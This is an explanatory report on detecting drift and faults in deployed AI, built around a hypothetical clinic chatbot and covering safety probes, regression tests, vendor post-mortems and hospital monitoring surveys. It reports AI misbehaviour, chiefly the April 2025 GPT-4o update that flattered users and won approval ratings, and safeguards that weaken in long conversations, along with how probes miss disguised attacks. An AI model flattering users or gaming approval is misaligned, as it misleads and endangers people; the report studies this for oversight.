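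If 20 of the clinic's 2,000 daily messages were high-stakes, the probe would catch about nine of them and raise about 20 false alarms. The judge would catch 11. Real messages might be harder than the test, since the researchers removed ambiguous cases. Single words also misled the probe, which flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit but not the same question with "emergency" deleted. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it considerably, and a nurse could label that many in an afternoon.

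Google DeepMind has applied its findings about probes to the public version of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes in the table on short prompts and conversations, then tried them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code.

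| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% |
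| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short stretch | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

The first probe missed nearly every long attack because a short request has almost no effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The second raised false alarms on long harmless code, presumably because that much code is likely to include a few tokens that look suspicious. The third averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which largely solved both problems. It still did worse than the judge on attacks that developed over several turns, and it missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, compared with 21% for the judge.

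Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the judge. They got the lowest error by combining the two, using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones. This cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything and was slightly more accurate, although the margins of error overlap. The clinic could combine a probe and a judge in the same way if it ran its own model.

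Probes can also flag errors while the model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87. Small trainable additions to the model raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, had an AUC of 0.71 and requires far more computation.

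These scores measure agreement with labels from another language model that could search the web. When the researchers planted known errors in text, that labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items as errors.

### Probes after a model update

A probe learns from the activations of one version of a model, and an update can change those activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways and ran the old probes on the new versions. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training, did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

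Probes for personal data had a drop of that size most often, in 57% of cases, against 36% for harmful requests and 8% for the probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Some of the updates had retrained the models to remove personal data, which may explain part of the difference. Duan repaired every probe that needed it by running the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones.

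But a probe can keep almost the same AUC and still raise many more false alarms at its old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and left them unchanged when the model was updated. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. For the clinic, that would mean about 300 false alarms a day instead of 20.

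Because the AUC measures only how scores are ranked, it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. If the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of those inputs. If all the scores then rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%.

A model update can also make a probe miss more harmful prompts, which is harder to notice than a rise in false alarms. When Mistral's 7B chat model moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. False alarms also fell by about 95%, which a developer might welcome.

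Shire and Kim compared the false-alarm rate before and after each update. In their first set of comparisons, where most updates turned raw models into chat models, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine. In the second set, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The second set is closer to what a developer with a working chatbot would face.

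The two studies found different drops in AUC. Duan's probes read only the last token of a prompt, at six fixed depths in the model, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and chose the best layer for each model, which may have made their probes more robust. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reduced the drop by representing each activation as its similarities to a set of reference examples. After a small Qwen model was fine-tuned, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUC, while probes using these similarities lost fewer than 5.

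Refitting can take little work. A developer can keep 1,000 harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and set a new bound that flags 1% of them. In Shire and Kim's first set, this brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. A mapping like Duan's was not enough on its own, because in Shire and Kim's tests this kind of repair often left the false-alarm rate more than 50% off target. The developer also needs a stored set of harmful prompts to measure how many the probe now misses.

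*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in a model's training could still steer the finished chat model. But typical projections onto a direction can shift even while it keeps its effect on behaviour, so the developer may be able to keep the direction but would still have to check its bound.

Even without an update, a monitor with a good AUC can miss bad cases or raise too many false alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. Another test had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even if a monitor flags none of 23 cases, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence.

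### Access to the model and undefined traits

If the clinic rents a closed model, it would need a separate open model to read the replies, like the observer model that Rathmayr and colleagues used. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model could detect invented details in another's text. But paying for a second model removes much of the cost advantage over a judge. Building a monitor in therefore makes much more sense for a company that runs its own model and controls when it changes. Internal readings may also become more valuable to such companies, because *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring.

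Developers also have to decide what a probe should look for, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that this leaves a blind spot wherever developers overlook a risk. The Assistant Axis partly avoids this problem because it can detect a model moving away from its usual character in ways that nobody has named, but it can miss wrong advice from a model that still behaves like an ordinary assistant.

Of the four areas a guardrail might cover, health and safety has the most evidence, which comes from the probes for high-stakes messages and harmful requests. The evidence on accuracy mainly concerns invented details. For privacy, Duan's probes detected personal data in a prompt, with a median AUC of 0.85 before any update, but were not tested on whether a reply disclosed that data to the wrong person. None of these studies tested a probe for unequal treatment of different groups, which can usually be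 seen only across many cases.

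## Deployed language models: repeated tests and company post-mortems

A clinic that uses a vendor's closed model can check for drift by asking it the same questions every week and comparing the answers, even though the clinic cannot read the model's activations. Researchers have tested commercial models this way since at least 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of faults that their own checks missed.

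### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported the best-known of these tests in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to solve 50 easy programming problems and return only the code. The researchers sent each reply, unedited, to a website that runs programs and checks their results. The website accepted 52% of replies from the March version of GPT-4 and 10% from the June version.

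Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the paper showed changed behaviour and no loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat. Cheaper training afterwards changes how it responds to a given prompt. By June, GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and those marks stopped the program from running. Chen and colleagues' paper also gives the scores with everything except the code removed:

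| Model | Version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | June | 2% | 48% |

So GPT-4's code had probably improved, but with only 50 problems, the rise from 52% to 70% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

The dispute over the paper's other striking result, on prime numbers, is less clear-cut. The first version of the test used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, and they concluded that both versions were equally bad. A later version of the paper used 500 numbers of each kind, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The likely reason is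 that Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random, so many were divisible by 2 or 3, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently spot the easy ones. The June version may have kept that ability, but it no longer worked through the steps when the prompt asked it to.

For a developer, the difference between changed behaviour and lost ability matters mostly because they need different repairs. A product that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June either way. If only the format has changed, a line of code that strips out the marks will fix it, but if the model has lost ability, the developer needs a different model. Format can also hide a model's ability from the start. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering program that expected replies in a fixed layout, and GPT-4's score with it rose from 1.2% in March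 to 37.8% in June. In one March example, GPT-4 found the right answer but the program couldn't read it.

It therefore makes sense to score every reply twice, once for whether the software can use it and once for whether the content is right. The two scores still differ with newer models. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of upgrades to commercial models, reports that after the latest upgrade, results on an instruction-following benchmark fell 3.9 points under strict scoring and 0.04 points under loose scoring.

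Chen and colleagues also ran a form of what Kaplan calls a null test. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers to an opinion survey changed. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions because OpenAI offered both under dated names. A developer who had used the March version's dated name would have kept that version until OpenAI withdrew it. But a developer can also use a general name, or alias, which the vendor may switch to a new version at any time.

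Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked what nine vendors disclose about such changes. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in its safety tests. Six vendors' terms of service restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which might deter outside testers. One person scored the vendors from public documents, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

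A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from mid-August and early October 2025, both run through OpenAI's API, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Different teams ran the two rounds, which might explain some of the difference, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both.

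Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor for changes of this kind. Every hour it sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, as logarithms. These wobble from hour to hour even when nothing has changed, so the monitor averages them over 24 requests and compares each average with that of the previous 24:

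$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{now}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens seen in either set. The monitor reports a change only if $S$ is above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

In more than four months of tracking 189 services from ten companies, the monitor reported 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 involved open models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. The monitor reported none for OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. No one has confirmed any of the 37, so the monitor has no measured false-alarm rate in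 live use.

Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at one OpenAI model's prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test. The cheap method was also slightly better at distinguishing altered copies of five open models from unchanged ones, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.878. But it can't distinguish an improvement from a fault, or a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. The clinic could use it to detect a change and then run a longer test.

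### Testing an update before adopting it

That longer test is usually a regression set, a fixed list of questions that the developer runs on both the old version and the new one. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a procedure in which the developer writes down what the application needs, groups the test questions by the kind of failure they would reveal, and sets a separate bound for each group so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. If the new version misses any bound, a gate holds it back until someone has reviewed it. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, at least 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may have a security fault.

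In their own small trial, they ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, while structured output changed from model to model. One database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, under the same model name. They suspect an unannounced change, but with so few runs the difference might have been chance. They also admit they set their bounds by intuition.

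Asking each question several times can make such a gate much more likely to catch a fault. Suppose the clinic's set has 30 questions about chest pain, every reply must contain the ambulance advice, and the new version omits it 5% of the time. If the clinic asks each question once, the new version has a 21% chance of passing. If it asks each five times, the chance falls below 0.1%, provided the omissions are independent. If the omissions all come from two or three oddly worded questions, repeating the other questions doesn't help. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* cites measurements on open models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed.

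Total scores hide changes that cancel out. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in March 2023 to 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. For both to be true, between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these negative flips and measures them as a share of the questions the old version got right:

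$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right})$$

For the medical exam, that is 5% to 9.5%. As the paper's title indicates, no single signal predicts which answers will flip, so the developer has to run the questions to find out. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark it examined.

Comparing the versions question by question also gives a more sensitive test. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 500 questions and the new one fails 18. If the clinic treats the results as two separate samples, a rise that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If it compares individual questions and finds that 12 got worse and 4 got better, the corresponding figure is 3.8%, the probability of getting at least 12 heads in 16 coin tosses.

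Some changes are a matter of what the system does with a request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions $t$ and $t+1$:

$$D_{t,t+1} = P\left(g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right)$$

where $g(x)$ is the outcome for request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. If 10 of the clinic's 500 test questions move from the assistant to a nurse and 10 others move from a nurse to the assistant, the nurses' workload looks unchanged, but $D$ is 4%. Someone should read those 20 cases. The measure can't detect a change within an answer. When the vendor's overnight update removed the ambulance advice, the assistant still answered every question about chest pain, so $D$ would have been zero.

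Abbas and colleagues propose running each update on a fixed set of questions, so that versions can be compared, and on a fresh set that covers questions patients have only recently begun to ask. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model's own variability and little from the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. Kaplan also recommends that the tests cover the reasoning settings the developer uses. After training on harmful advice, one model's answers looked almost normal when it reasoned first but shifted clearly when it didn't.

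A test gate works only if the developer controls when the update arrives. If the clinic calls the model through an alias, it can run the same tests, but patients may already be talking to the new version.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT, April 2025

Faults still get through in vendors' own updates, which they control and can test at length. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several training changes that had each looked useful. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

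OpenAI checked the new version with fixed test sets, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert staff, and an A/B test that gave it to a small number of users. The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the fixed-test and A/B results when it decided to release the model.

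The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval will score well on such ratings. The clinic would make the same mistake if it tuned its assistant on patients' star ratings and then used those ratings to monitor it. Measuring flattery from the model's activations, as with the persona vectors described earlier, would at least have provided a separate measure.

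The release was complete on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. They made the first fix that night, about three days after the release began, by changing the system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account doesn't separate what its internal signals showed from what users reported. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up.

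OpenAI said afterwards it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first.

### Three bugs at Anthropic, August and September 2025

Claude began to give worse replies in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model, not to the model itself.

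| Bug | Introduced | Effect | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse replies for 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Wrong setting on one type of server | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

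Anthropic used benchmarks, safety tests, performance metrics and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but at first their reports looked like normal feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug. On 29 August a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers and complaints jumped, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

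Some invented failure rates show why the first bug was hard to see in an average. Suppose 10% of normal replies and 20% of misrouted ones contain a mistake. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall mistake rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for dangerous advice, the company would have to label about 870,000 replies for an 80% chance of noticing that rise. If 16% were misrouted, it would need to label about 2,300. If it labelled replies from each group of servers separately, about 70 from the faulty group would be enough. The overall share of requests misrouted also didn't reflect what individual users experienced, since a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

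A simple rule that flags Thai script in replies to English questions, however, could have caught the stray characters, and Anthropic has since added a pre-release test for unexpected characters. It also said it had developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones and would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company credits detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs.

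### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, identifies three changes to the product. The model and the API were unaffected, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days | Result of internal checks |
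|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly lower quality, much faster replies |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Tests had shown that the first change slightly reduced quality, and Anthropic accepted the loss for the sake of speed, so this was hardly a failure of monitoring. The company changed its mind after customers said they would rather wait.

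The second was a bug. When someone came back to a session after an hour's break, the software was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, but it cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working without its earlier reasoning for the choices it had made. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), a developer, disagrees in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, his comment on the post. He had 11 such sessions open and estimates that he spends more time in them than in new ones, so a test set built only from new sessions would leave out much of his work.

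The third change was an instruction to limit the model's text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and they withdrew the instruction. The test was therefore available within days of the release, but the company hadn't run it beforehand.

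Users were the first to notice Claude Code's decline. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from ordinary variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The last repair came 47 days after the first change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the accusation that it wasn't open with users.

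Stella Laurenzo, who is outside the company, also measured the change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first. The post-mortem doesn't confirm all of these findings, but it describes matching symptoms. Any developer who keeps logs could track how often an agent reads before it edits, because the count needs no labels.

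Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more of its staff use the public version, and gradually release changes that might reduce quality, allowing time to watch each one.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A regression set made of single questions can miss failures that appear only in long conversations, and this gap matters most for health and safety. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that it should have withheld. The company also said that its filter had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier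 had underestimated how serious the content was.

This weakening happens within a conversation, but a shift toward longer conversations can make a whole service drift, just as a change in the mix of patients can. If an assistant fails in 1% of short conversations and 10% of long ones, and long conversations grow from 5% to 15% of the total, the overall failure rate rises from 1.45% to 2.35%. Tests that ask only one question would still give the same results as before.

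OpenAI has worked on the problem since. In September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the latest models stayed above 95% reliability on a new test set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The company also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the tests it runs before every release.

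By May 2026 OpenAI was also dealing with risks that build up over several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT consults these notes only when there is a serious safety concern. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting points, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

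All these results come from OpenAI's own tests, most of them on deliberately hard cases, so they don't show how often the models fail in ordinary long conversations. That rate is difficult to measure. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which would be one message a day at the clinic's volume, and the clinicians who graded responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. For a small service, written test conversations of 50 or 100 turns are probably the only practical way to check.

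### How often do monitors miss a fault?

The three post-mortems can't show how often monitoring catches faults, because companies write them about failures that became public. Suppose two companies each have 20 faults a year. The first company's monitoring catches 18 before anyone notices, and customers discover the other two. The second company's monitoring catches two, customers discover two, and 16 go unrecognised. Each company publishes two post-mortems about faults its monitoring missed, though the first detected 90% of its faults and the second detected 10%.

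The post-mortems are still good evidence of how monitoring fails. OpenAI had no test for the fault. Anthropic's tests in 2025 were too noisy to reveal a problem that affected a small share of traffic, and in 2026 its staff often used a different version from the one its customers used. Outsiders can check only part of these accounts because the companies hold the logs, and the companies also have reputations to protect.

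Published cases in which a monitor gave the first warning are much rarer. The clearest comes from OpenAI, which in July 2026 described an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This isn't quite a case of drift, because the model hadn't changed as far as one can tell from the account, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the first warning came from an automatic alert or a person. The Mayo Clinic's run counts are a better example of routine monitoring, but most of the clinic's programs aren't language models. Chauvin and colleagues' monitor may well have detected some of its 37 changes before anyone else did, but this can't be known without confirmation.

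A developer can estimate its monitor's detection rate by planting faults. The clinic might make ten copies of its assistant and put a different fault in each, such as a missing required instruction or a fraction of requests sent to an older model. It would then run stored conversations through the copies and count how many triggered an alert. If the monitor caught nine of the ten, its true detection rate for faults like these could still be as low as 61% at 95% confidence.

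## What organisations monitor and what happens after an alert

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Most hospitals say they check it, with 82% checking for accuracy and 74% for bias, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant's account of the survey. But ASTP found that fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models, so the 82% could include hospitals that tested only one of several models.

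The figures were lower a year earlier. In a study of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023, summarised by the University of Minnesota, 61% of those using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Some of the rise may come from a difference in definition. The 2023 figures count only checks on the hospital's own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This stricter standard is useful because a model like Epic's sepsis score can be much more accurate in one hospital than in another.

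Neither survey shows how many hospitals would notice drift. The 2024 survey covered checks on models already in use, but it combined "evaluation or monitoring" in one category, so a single follow-up test may count the same as a daily control chart. The hospitals also reported on themselves and were not asked how many faults their checks had caught.

### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues covers a wider range of organisations. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants included companies that build models, companies that use them and outside evaluators.

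Many of their difficulties concern the basic parts of a drift monitor. Participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and said they needed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a repair. They lacked good labelled data to check live outputs against. One asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when the developer keeps intervening. For example, if the clinic rewrites the system prompt after every alert, it soon has no stable month to use as a baseline.

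Participants also said that a company cannot buy one monitor for everything, because each use of AI needs its own measures. One participant said this prevented their organisation from building a shared monitoring platform. Others described vendors who release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Organisations also cannot see some of the use, because employees ask AI services work questions through their personal accounts.

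Monitoring can create a privacy risk. To look for leaks, the clinic stores 2,000 conversations a day about people's health, and those logs could leak too. Removing names helps only partly. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that an outsider could identify a user from timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity, which an incident report might contain. In a small town, "asked about chest pain at 3.10 on Tuesday" might be enough. Summaries of many conversations are safer to share, but they leave out details a developer needs to find a fault.

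Participants repeatedly mentioned the cost of monitoring, the difficulty of hiring people who know what to watch, and customers who see monitoring as an extra they would rather not pay for.

A workshop report like this is good evidence that a problem exists, because people who run these systems described it. It can't show how common the problem is, because it doesn't count how many participants raised each point, and some findings rest on a single remark. NIST invited the people at the two smaller workshops and asked them directly about gaps, barriers and concerns, so it was bound to hear more about problems than about monitors that work. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report gives a total attendance of over 250, but the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The complaints are still believable, especially as the papers in the review describe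 many of the same ones. But the report contains no detection rates or false-alarm rates, and its workshops took place more than a year and a half ago.

### Alert fatigue

The NIST report mentions alert fatigue only among users who get too many requests for feedback, but engineers have it too. In an older study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, some of whom described alert fatigue as a problem when they were on call. One said they ignored most alerts and guessed that 90% needed no immediate action.

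If the clinic sets the bound at 50 failures a day and has one real drift a year, false alarms outnumber real drifts by about 24 to one. A developer who learns from experience that most alerts are false will start to skip them, so fatigue matters when choosing a bound.

Suppose failures then rise from 40 a day to 50. The monitor alerts on about half of all days, so a developer who investigates every alert finds the problem in two days on average. Investigating a random half of the alerts raises the average to about four days, and investigating a random tenth raises it to about 19. That is longer than the 11 days it would have taken with the bound at 60 and every alert investigated. A more sensitive monitor can therefore slow detection once people stop trusting it. The clinic should record how many alerts someone investigated, because a detection rate measured on the software alone doesn't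 account for ignored alerts.

### Who can act on an alert

At the clinic, one developer handles an alert from start to finish, but larger organisations split the work. Three-quarters of the hospitals in the 2024 survey said several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. That could mean several of them check each model, or that each assumes another is doing it. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who is responsible for fixing an incident and who "can act on it" if someone finds a problem.

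The organisation that sees the drift often can't repair it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals used predictive AI from the company that supplied their electronic health records, according to HIT Consultant. These hospitals see the patients and outcomes but usually can't retrain the model. The clinic is in the same position with its vendor's language model.

The clinic can still limit the harm while it waits for the vendor to fix the model. On the Tuesday when 66 replies failed instead of the usual 40, the assistant was producing about 26 extra faulty replies a day, which would add up to about 260 if the fix takes ten days. Switching off the whole assistant would prevent them, but it would also send 2,000 questions a day to the clinic's staff. Since most of the failures concerned chest pain, it makes more sense to send only those questions to a nurse and leave the rest running. The University of Michigan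 took a blunter approach in 2020 and paused its sepsis alerts. It could do this without repairing Epic's model because it had the power to turn the model off.

Someone needs the authority to stop the system before an alert arrives. A nurse who notices dangerous advice on a Saturday shouldn't have to wait until Monday for a manager. The person with this authority should also not be the only one with a reason to keep the system running.

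A dispute in Utah shows how hard this can be to settle once a system is live. In January 2026, Doctronic began a pilot in which its AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the 14 board members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply a day later, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that results from the first five months generally showed the AI agreeing with physicians, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

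### Utah's acne pilot

Utah's newest prescribing pilot goes further, because the AI starts treatments instead of renewing them. Adults with acne that isn't severe send the company Nolla Health pictures of their face and answer set questions. The AI then chooses from a list of approved treatments for the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how human review tapers off:

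| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

Tapering physician review makes economic sense. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month, and a few minutes of a physician's time could easily cost more. The taper also changes what review can achieve. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the physician finds it within about a day, when the patient may already have the cream. In the third, nobody looks at most prescriptions, so review can only monitor the overall error rate.

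How good a monitor it is depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the physician reads 50 prescriptions a week and 2% of all prescriptions are wrong. The chance of at least one error in the sample is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. In more than a third of weeks, then, the physician would find nothing wrong. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the chance of finding at least one error would rise to 87%, so a single error tells the company very little about whether the system has drifted. A bound of three errors would be better. It would give a false alarm in about 8% of weeks at the old rate and an alert in about 32% of weeks at the new one, for an average wait of about three weeks.

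Errors that affect only one group are harder to find. If one patient in ten has dark skin, a sample of 50 includes about five such patients. If the AI were wrong for 10% of patients with dark skin, the sample would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those errors. The company could fix this by sampling more patients from small groups.

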